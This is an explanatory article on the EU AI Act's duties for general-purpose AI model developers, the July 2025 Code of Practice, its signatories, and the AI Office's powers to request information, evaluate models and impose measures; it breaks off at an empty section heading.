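# The EU AI Act's transparency duties and codes of practice as incentives for AI developers

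## Who the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models bind, what they require and since when

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its articles cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a biometric identification tool, and set stricter duties for more dangerous uses. Chapter V covers the large models that companies build into those products. It binds the developers of these models, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. They must document how they made a model, share some of that information with others, publish a summary of the training data and, for the most capable models, look for severe risks and reduce them.

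Voluntary codes of practice accompany these duties. In them, companies commit to a particular way of complying. The main one is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code). Whether the duties and codes change what developers do, or only what they write down, depends in good part on who can read the documents developers produce and when a regulator can first punish them for not producing them.

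### Which models count

Article 3(63) of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems and applications. The definition applies however the developer sells or distributes the model, but it excludes models still in research or prototyping before release to the market.

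"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidelines in July 2025 that use the amount of computation in training as a yardstick. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six of these operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a fragment of a word) in the training text. A small model with a billion parameters would therefore reach 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens.

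The 10^23 figure is an indicator, and whether a model is general-purpose still depends on the legal definition. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes an example from the guidelines of a model that exceeds the figure and produces text but is not general-purpose, because it can only transcribe speech.

The law treats a model as having systemic risk above a second threshold of 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first. The European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as those that are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and could have a significant impact on the Union market. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over an AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. In a set of questions and answers, the Commission estimates that training at this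 scale costs tens of millions of euros and notes that only a handful of companies develop such models.

Compute measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do, so the threshold can wrongly include some models and miss others. The Act therefore also lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold if its impact is equivalent to that of models above it. A provider above the threshold can contest the classification, as DLA Piper explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Because the threshold is a count of operations, developers can tell early whether a model will cross it. The Act requires providers to notify the Commission once they know that they are developing a model with systemic risk, which may be long before anyone can use it.

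### Which companies count

The duties fall on the provider. Article 3(3), quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, "whether for payment or free of charge". A company that offers its model in the EU is a provider whether it is based in California, China or Paris.

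The rules also apply to a company that keeps its model to itself and sells only a product built on it. Under Recital 97, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it to use. Models used purely for internal processes are exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a limit that matters for laboratories that use their strongest models in-house before release. These provisions have less force than they would in an article, because a recital guides the reading of a law but is not itself an operative rule.

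Downstream providers are companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, such as a bank that runs its customer-service assistant on a model rented from a large laboratory. A downstream company that retrains the model may become the provider of the modified version, in which case its documentation duties cover only the modification.

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. Only the Commission has authority over these models, but national authorities supervise many of the AI systems built on these models.

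### Four audiences

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. They differ mostly in who receives information as a result.

Providers must draw up technical documentation and keep it current. They need not file it in advance, but the AI Office and national authorities can ask for it. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. According to Prighter's *Annex XI*, these include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the release date and methods of distribution, the architecture and number of parameters, and the types of input and output. The documentation must also cover the training process, data, compute and energy use. The required detail varies with the model's size and risk.

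Downstream providers receive a different set of information, and they don't depend on a regulator to get it. The information must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. *Annex XII*, as published by the European Commission, overlaps with Annex XI on the general description. It adds details such as software versions, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and how the model interacts with external hardware or software. It also covers the type and origin of the training data and how the data was curated, but not compute or energy.

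The only document providers must make public is a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, which follows a template from the AI Office. The remaining duty in Article 53 is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightholders who have reserved their works from data mining, but providers do not have to publish this policy.

The Act's transparency duties towards ordinary users are in a separate provision, Article 50, which applies to AI systems, not models. Companies must make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI, label deepfakes, and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Chatbot users learn from these disclosures that a machine wrote the text, but not how the machine was developed.

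### The Model Documentation Form

How the information divides is easiest to see in the form that comes with the Code's transparency chapter. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, who led the working group on that chapter, merged the two annexes into a single document. Signatories commit to having all the information in it on record when they place a model on the market, though they may use another layout. Beside each field are three boxes, and a cross in a box marks the information as intended for the AI Office, for national authorities or for downstream providers. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* sorts the main fields like this:

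| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, release dates, general architecture, types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable kinds of AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of training data, methods of curation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
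| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days | A range | No |
| Training methods and reasons for key design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider obtained the data and screened it for illegal content and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy for training, compute for running the model | Yes | Yes | No |
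| Hardware, software and technical means for integration | No | No | Yes |

The AI Office can obtain nearly all the information on the form. National authorities can obtain much of the same information, with less precise figures where the numbers are commercially sensitive, and downstream providers can obtain what an engineer needs to integrate the model. The form has no category for the public, and the Code only encourages signatories to consider whether they can publish the documentation, in whole or in part.

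Even the fullest version of the form is short, with recommended lengths of 20 words for the architecture, 400 for the training process and 200 for how and why the developer made its key design choices. It also has no field for test results, which is odd because Article 53 includes "the results of its evaluation" in the technical documentation. A provider could complete the form without recording any scores or known failures. For models with systemic risk, the Code's safety and security chapter covers these in separate documents. For other models, an authority would have to request information beyond the form, which it may do where its tasks make that necessary.

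Downstream providers can also request further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Signatories commit to answering within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The model provider's trade secrets limit what it has to reveal. Signatories also commit to updating the documentation when the model changes and to keeping earlier versions until ten years after the model's release, so an investigator could in principle see what a company recorded at the time.

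### Confidentiality and the open-source exemption

By design, most of this information will never become public. Article 53(7) places everything that authorities obtain under the confidentiality rules of Article 78, which protect intellectual property, business information and trade secrets. Officials who receive a form must also guard it against theft. Under the Code, authorities must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and ask only for items strictly necessary for the task in hand, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. Article 53 gives researchers, journalists and competitors no right to see the file.

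There are decent reasons to keep this documentation confidential. Rivals would most like to read about training methods and data selection, and companies would presumably write less if they expected the document to become public. But outsiders can't check whether the file is accurate, or whether it exists. Only a regulator who asks for the documentation or a business customer who needs it can use it to put pressure on a company.

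Open-source models have lighter duties. A provider need not prepare documentation for authorities or downstream providers if it releases the model under a free licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and publishes the parameters along with information on the architecture and usage. Making the weights downloadable isn't enough if, for example, the licence forbids modification. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption is understandable because anyone can inspect such a model, but the weights reveal little about the data or design choices behind them, which Annex XI covers.

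The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company that gives away a model trained with more than 10^25 operations must provide the same documents as one that sells access to such a model.

### What systemic risk adds

Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. These duties go beyond transparency because providers must act on dangers as well as describe them. They still produce a lot of documentation, and its main reader is again the AI Office.

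The Act largely leaves open how much testing is enough and how low a risk must be before release. The Code's safety and security chapter gives most of the practical detail. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it for this purpose.

### The dates, and what the AI Omnibus moved

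The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office received information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. On 2 August 2026, the Office gained the power to compel answers and impose fines, and the duties to users under Article 50 began to apply.

The third date, 2 August 2027, is the deadline under Article 111(3) for providers to make models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 comply. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, summarised this as enforcement after one year for new models and after two years for existing ones.

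In July 2026, a few weeks before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. It has been in force since 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. News of a delay to the AI Act caused some confusion about what had been delayed. The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes this clear.

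The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed purposes such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The Omnibus also gave companies four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to put machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026.

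The amendments did not change the core rules on general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 55, which cover classification, the notification duty and the obligations. They also left the start date in Article 113(b) and the grace period in Article 111(3) unchanged. The related changes concern supervision and procedure. The AI Office gained exclusive authority over most AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model or by a company in the same group, so it will usually oversee both a laboratory's model and its chatbot. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity by a formal legal act, and instead publishes an assessment of the code's adequacy.

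The postponement affects model developers indirectly. One purpose of the Annex XII package is to let downstream providers meet their own obligations, the heaviest of which are the high-risk rules. A company building a medical device on another company's model has less reason to press its supplier for documents in 2026 than it will have in 2028. The Omnibus strengthened the device maker's position for that later date. Under the amended Article 25(4), which is in the postponed chapter, the supplier of a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give.

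### Two models compared

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a language model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.25 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 300 times the lower threshold and three times the higher one. The company begins selling access to the model in the EU in October 2026, together with a chatbot. A rival had released a model of the same size, with its own chatbot, in 2024.

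| Duty | Model of October 2026 | Model of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy, public training-data summary | At release | By 2 August 2027 |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force at release | By 2 August 2027 |
| Making clear to chatbot users that they are dealing with an AI | At launch | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on the chatbot's output | At launch | By 2 December 2026 |

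Before October, the developer of the newer model had to notify the Commission as soon as it knew that the training run would pass 10^25 floating-point operations. On the day of release, the AI Office already had its full powers, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. If the company has signed the Code, it has to keep the model's documentation until October 2036.

Its form would give the AI Office the compute figure, 3.0 × 10^25 operations. A national authority would see only the order of magnitude, 10^25. A downstream provider would learn that the model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters but would get no compute figure. The public would have the training-data summary and whatever else the company chose to announce.

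The rival has had to mark its chatbot's output since 2 December 2026, but it doesn't have to document the underlying model until eight months later, in August 2027. The two models are equally large and, by the Act's own measure, equally risky. Developers replace their models quickly, so a company that withdraws a 2024 model before August 2027 may never have to document it.

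## What a code of practice is in law and what signing one changes

Articles 53 and 55 bind developers whether or not they have signed a code of practice, but leave many details unspecified. For example, Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", and no article explains which protocols those are. Codes of practice, harmonised standards and Commission guidelines can all fill such gaps. They differ in legal weight, and what a developer gains by signing the Code depends on that difference.

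### Demonstrating compliance and being presumed to comply

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act, which are almost identical, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Following a harmonised standard does more, because it gives a provider "the presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces both articles.

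A presumption of compliance shifts the burden of proof to the regulator, which has to show that the company does not comply. A company that relies on a code still has to show that it complies. The code gives it an accepted way to do so, but the Commission decides whether it has succeeded.

Suppose a signatory describes its training process in the 400 words that the Model Documentation Form recommends, but the description is vague. Because the form is part of a code, the company has to persuade the Commission that the description satisfies Article 53. If the form were part of a harmonised standard and the company had followed it, the Commission would have to explain why the description fell short.

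Recital 41 of the AI Omnibus, as the European Union published it in July 2026, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. Summaries of the Act often blur this point. PPC Land, for instance, had earlier reported that providers who implement an adequate code "demonstrate compliance" with the Act, which makes compliance sound automatic.

For now, no provider of a general-purpose model can choose the stronger option of following a harmonised standard. When the Code came out, no such standard existed for these models, and the Commission had not yet asked the European standardisation bodies to write one. Once a standard exists, the wording of the two articles suggests that providers will lose the right to rely on the Code for the duties concerned.

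Guidelines are weaker still. The European Commission says its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models are not legally binding, though they reflect its interpretation of the Act and will guide enforcement. A provider may disagree with them, and if the disagreement leads to a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Court does not have to follow the Commission's interpretation.

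| Instrument | Author | Whom it binds | Effect on proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article of the Act | Parliament and Council | Every provider it covers | Before fining, the Commission must find that the provider broke it intentionally or negligently |
| Harmonised standard | European standardisation bodies, at the Commission's request | Nobody, though a company may choose to follow it | The Commission presumes that a company following it complies |
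| Code of practice | For the Code, independent experts | Signatories, by their own commitment | A company may use it to show compliance, and the Commission judges the result |
| Commission guidelines | The Commission | No provider | None in law, but they show what the Commission will accept |

### How the Code came about

Codes of practice came into the Act late. In November 2023, while Parliament and Council were negotiating the final text, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind generative AI and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. The final Act contains both binding duties and codes that work out the detail.

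The AI Office started the drafting in July 2024, days before the Act entered into force. It appointed thirteen independent experts to chair the work and write the text. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the final Code, more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part. The experts worked through over 1,600 written submissions and held 40 workshops.

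The chairs of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and changed the text a good deal between them. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the third draft contained two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for providers of models with systemic risk. By then the chairs had dropped the key performance indicators, which would have measured how well signatories kept their commitments, and had tightened the reporting commitments instead.

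Article 56 required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the final version appeared on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then assessed the Code as adequate, meaning it covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 well enough for providers to rely on it.

Article 56 lists the training-data summary as a subject for codes of practice, but the Code does not cover it. The AI Office wrote the template for the summary itself, and Article 53(1)(d) requires companies to use it whether or not they sign the Code.

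### What the Omnibus took away

Until July 2026 the Commission could also give a code "general validity" across the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under powers in the original law. The Act did not define that term. On one reading, every provider would have had to measure itself against the Code, whether or not it had signed.

The Omnibus deleted the power to approve codes by implementing act, for both the Code and the marking code. According to Recital 41, codes have so little legal effect that there is no strict need for such approval. The many older accounts of the Act that mention general validity are therefore out of date. In the version of Article 56(6) that the European Parliament and Council adopted, the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Previously, the AI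 Office and the Board assessed this together.

The change also cleared up an ambiguity. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) distinguish companies that adhere to an "approved" code from those that don't, but the old Article 56 used the word "approve" only for the implementing act. The Commission never adopted such an act for the Code, so one could have argued that signatories were relying on an unapproved code. Recital 41 now explains that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. It cites Article 54(2), presumably in error for Article 55(2), since Article 54(2) concerns the representatives that foreign providers appoint in the EU.

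The Commission can no longer extend a code to companies that refuse it. But under Article 56(9) it may still lay down common rules for all companies by implementing act if no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the assessment finds the code inadequate.

### What a company gets by signing

The main benefit of signing is narrower supervision. According to the European Commission's general FAQ, the Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code. Signatories also enjoy "increased trust" because they are open about what they do to comply.

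Companies that don't sign the Code must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. The FAQ suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with the Code's, so a company that rejects the Code may still end up going through it measure by measure. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models throughout a model's life. The Commission says this is because it knows less about how they comply and will typically need more detail.

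Signing can also affect a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in codes of practice when it sets the amount, but doesn't specify how much they count or whether they raise or lower the fine. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, reports that adherence "may be a mitigating factor". A company that has kept its commitments can therefore hope for a lower fine, but there is no fixed discount. Signing might even hurt a company that then ignored the Code, since it would be harder for the company to argue that it didn't know what good practice was.

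Signatories can also join the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. Most have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. When a commitment in the Code is unclear, members can discuss what it requires with the AI Office. Companies that haven't signed can't join, although the AI Office may later compare their practices with the Code as members have come to understand it.

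### The first-year leniency

With 23 days to prepare, few companies could have met every commitment on time. In its questions and answers on the final Code, the European Commission stated that if signatories did not implement everything at once, the AI Office "will not consider them to have broken their commitments" and would not reproach them for violating the Act. It would treat them as acting in good faith and work with them towards full compliance. This promise covered only the year before enforcement began.

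The European Commission's general FAQ is worded more cautiously. Under it, the Office "will not necessarily" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments, for example on cybersecurity measures, which take time to put in place. The FAQ sets no end date for this approach, but it doesn't commit the Office to overlooking violations of the Act.

The promise of leniency spared signatories no immediate penalty, because the Commission had no power to fine anyone during that first year. It would matter more if the Commission later examined a company's conduct between August 2025 and August 2026. Companies outside the Code had no comparable assurance. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reported that this was one reason Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, lawyers at William Fry, questioned how voluntary the Code was.

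### Breaking the Code or leaving it

Article 101 lists the grounds for a fine: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model. Breaking a code of practice isn't one of these grounds, so the Commission can fine a signatory that misses a commitment only if it finds that one of them applies.

The AI Office monitors whether signatories keep their commitments under the Code and may ask a company why it broke one. The company has still complied with the law if it meets the duty in another adequate way. If it doesn't, the missed commitment may well be the first sign of an infringement.

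A signatory may also withdraw at any time. Its duties under the Act stay the same, but it then has to show compliance by other means, like any company that never signed. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027, and signatories will be free to accept or decline the updated text.

### Who has signed

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission announced some 26 signatories, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories:

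- **Large technology companies and AI laboratories:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.
- **Other companies:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. The shorter list doesn't prove that anyone withdrew. The Commission publishes names only with a company's agreement and warns that some signatories may not appear immediately, and companies also merge or change their names.

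Signing involves much less for many of the smaller companies than for Google or OpenAI. Article 56(7) lets providers without a systemic-risk model commit only to the duties in Article 53, which the transparency and copyright chapters cover. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, an option Article 56(7) doesn't cover. The Commission accepted this on the condition that xAI show by other means how it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

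Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. It announced this on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code appeared, as Khayat, a lawyer at the French firm UGGC Avocats, records. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote publicly that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act. He also warned that it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and the European businesses that wanted to build on them.

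Other companies, including the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, are also missing from the list of signatories but have not drawn public attention to their absence. If they place general-purpose models on the EU market, they have the same duties as Meta.

### Does the Code add duties to the Act?

Kaplan's complaint about scope rests on an argument with four steps:

1. The Act leaves a lot open. Article 53 requires providers to inform downstream companies, for example, but sets no deadline for answering their questions.
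2. The Code fills these gaps with specifics that no article contains.
3. A company that doesn't sign must justify its own practice, preferably by comparing it with the Code, and can expect closer scrutiny.
4. A rule that a company must either follow or justify departing from is a duty, whatever its official name.

If all four are right, the Code imposes duties that Parliament and Council never passed.

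Few dispute that someone had to fill in the Act's details after it passed. Interface, a European think tank, describes the Act as deliberately broad because specific rules for a fast-moving technology would soon be obsolete, but says vague rules leave companies unsure what compliance looks like.

Signing the Code commits a provider to some things the Act does not require. Signatories commit to answering downstream providers within 14 days, and the Act sets no such deadline. They also commit to keeping documentation for ten years, but how much this adds depends on where the provider is based. Article 54 already requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, so the Code adds little here for OpenAI. Mistral is based in France and needs no representative, and Articles 53 and 54 set no period for a company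 in its position, so it took on the ten-year commitment by signing.

The objection becomes much weaker at the third step, because most of the pressure comes from the Act itself. Parliament and Council wrote in Article 53(4) that companies outside a code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission added the gap analysis and the warning about extra requests in its guidance, which does not have the force of law.

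The European Commission denies the fourth step. It says the Code "does not impose obligations" and neither extends existing duties nor creates additional burdens. It is right about obligations, because a company that takes 20 days to answer a downstream provider has not broken any article of the Act if it can show that the provider got what it needed. The claim about burdens is harder to accept, because a company that hasn't signed the Code may have to compare its whole practice with a long document, which is a lot of work.

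The Omnibus weakened the objection further by removing the Commission's power to give a code general validity. While the Commission had that power, Meta had reason to fear that the Code it had refused to sign would one day apply to it anyway. The objection now depends on whether the AI Office accepts methods that differ from the Code's but work as well. If it does, the Code is optional, but if in practice it accepts only the Code's own measures, Kaplan was largely right.

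### Does industry influence weaken the law?

Critics on the other side worry that the companies had too much say. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Developers want commitments that are cheap to keep.
2. They had better access to the drafters than anyone else.
3. The Code is of little use unless the largest developers sign it, so the drafters had to write something those companies would accept.
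4. The Commission supervises signatories by checking their adherence to the Code, so whatever the Code leaves out is likely to escape attention.

On this view, the companies have softened the law that binds them.

The second step is well supported. The AI Office invited providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly met the chairs in large plenary sessions where few could speak. Article 56(3) of the Act makes a similar distinction. It allows the AI Office to invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academics and other groups "may support the process". A defender of the arrangement would reply that developers know the technology best and alone have to carry out the commitments.

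The third step is plausible, but its effect is difficult to measure. Independent experts wrote the text, and the companies had no vote on it. The removal of the performance indicators fits the critics' account, since Article 56(4) mentions such indicators. But it mentions them only "as appropriate", and the chairs strengthened the reporting commitments at the same time. The removal isn't proof of lobbying without evidence of who asked for it. Meta's refusal to sign is some evidence that the industry didn't simply get its way, but it's little help in judging how much influence the other companies had.

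The best reply to the fourth step is that codes have limited legal effect. Signing brings no presumption of conformity, so a weak commitment in a code doesn't reduce what the Act requires. For example, the Model Documentation Form omits evaluation results, but the AI Office can still ask a signatory for them because Article 53 requires them. The Commission could also find the Code inadequate and write common rules to replace it.

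These safeguards only work if someone uses them. The Commission has announced that it will focus on adherence to the Code, so it would have to decide, in a particular case, to look beyond it. The concern continues after drafting, because signatories in the Taskforce still discuss with the AI Office how to apply the Code. The law allows the Commission to be stricter than the Code, and whether the companies' influence matters depends on whether the Commission ever uses that power.

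### One late answer, three developers

A hypothetical case shows how voluntary the Code is. A bank builds a customer-service assistant on a rented model, asks the developer which languages the model makes the most mistakes in, and waits six weeks for an answer. The case has three versions, in which the developer is Google, xAI or Meta. In each version, all the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to the model.

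Google signed the whole Code, so it is 28 days past the Code's 14-day deadline unless it can show exceptional circumstances. The AI Office can raise the delay as a question of adherence to the Code. It can fine Google for failing to give the bank the information that Article 53 requires, but not for missing the deadline alone. If Google objected to the deadline, it could leave the Code immediately, but it would still owe the bank the information and would have to explain to the AI Office how its own arrangements met the duty.

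xAI never accepted the deadline, since it didn't sign the transparency chapter. It has to show that its way of handling such questions gives customers a good understanding of the model. The AI Office would probably ask why six weeks was reasonable when other developers promise two. On systemic risk xAI is in the same position as Google, because it signed that chapter.

Meta has no deadline either, and it is in the same position as xAI on the bank's question. Both companies must also account for their copyright policies without the Code. Unlike xAI, Meta must also account for its handling of systemic risks without the Code, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models in that area. The bank can lodge a complaint against any of the three, because Article 89 gives downstream providers that right whether or not the developer has signed.

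Each company could have chosen differently about the Code, and each can still change its mind. Whether or not it signs, a company must meet its obligations under the Act and explain to the AI Office how it does so. By staying out, Meta keeps the freedom to design its own compliance procedures. How burdensome this is depends on how often the AI Office asks about those procedures and how hard the Office is to satisfy.

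## What the AI Office can do to a developer and what it has done

The AI Office can question a developer and test its model. The Commission can also order changes, take a model off the EU market and fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate. By early December 2026 it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, but had announced no model evaluations, orders or fines.

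The Act gives some of these powers to the Office and others to the Commission as a whole. Since the Office is part of the Commission, the division matters little to a developer.

| Step | What allows it | What the provider faces |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Nothing is needed | Questions without legal force |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need to assess compliance, or a justified request from the Scientific Panel | A deadline for documents and answers |
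| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or an inquiry into a systemic risk at EU level | Tests of the model, with access on the Commission's terms |
| Measures (Article 93) | Necessity and, for orders to reduce a risk, a serious concern after an evaluation | Changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act, or a failure to cooperate with one of the formal steps | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

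### Informal talks and formal questions

The European Commission regards its technical compliance dialogues with developers as "a first tool of choice". It planned to continue these talks after August 2026, if anything more intensively, and to use its formal powers where talks were not enough. The Act also provides for a more official "structured dialogue", which the Office may hold, but does not have to, before it requests information, access to a model or measures.

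Talks are quick, but a company probably doesn't risk a fine by giving a wrong answer in one. Article 101 lists "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in the same clause as formal requests, so it most naturally covers only answers to those requests. A formal request can therefore matter even when it repeats questions the company has already answered.

*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach. Its request must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false answers. A provider may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they write.

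The Act treats failing to answer a request for information as seriously as answering falsely, but in practice the Commission seems to give companies a second chance. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if the first goes unanswered, and only then does the company risk a fine. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term. Under that law, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty but can't lie in response, and the Commission can punish silence only after demanding the information by formal decision.

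### Access to the model

In an evaluation, the Office or its experts test the model themselves. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information from a formal request isn't enough to judge compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. The second ground applies only to models with systemic risk, but it doesn't require any sign that the company broke a rule. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board.

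Article 92 gives little detail on how much access the Commission can demand, mentioning source code, APIs (the interfaces through which customers' software uses a model) and other "appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is far more specific. It lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

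Testers can learn much more with a model's weights than through an API. Through an API, they see only the model's answers, often after the developer's filters have removed the dangerous ones. With the weights, they can strip out safeguards or retrain the model to find out what someone who stole it could do with it.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would track the testers' activity. Otherwise a developer could learn which tests the Commission uses and prepare its next model for them.

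The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the tests. When judging their independence, it must consider factors including shared ownership or staff and any contracts with a provider in the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because the people who know these models best have often worked for the companies that make them. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

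### Orders, recalls and binding promises

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, for example by publishing a missing training-data summary. The Commission can also tell a provider to reduce a systemic risk at EU level if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

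Article 93 doesn't mention orders to comply with Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can fine a company for a poor risk assessment, but it seems to need an evaluation before it can order particular safeguards, so it can act faster when a document is missing than when a model is dangerous.

The implementing regulation partly fills this gap. In urgent cases that risk serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, so a company subject to such an order might argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the legislators had not granted.

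A recall's effect depends on how the developer distributes the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off European customers within hours, but nobody can collect all the copies once people have downloaded the weights.

The provider of a model with systemic risk can sometimes avoid an order by offering, during a structured dialogue, to take measures against such a risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by changing their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

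A company can leave the Code whenever it likes, but it can't withdraw from a commitment that the Commission has made binding. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks the commitment or gave misleading information, or if the risks from the model have changed significantly.

### How a fine comes about

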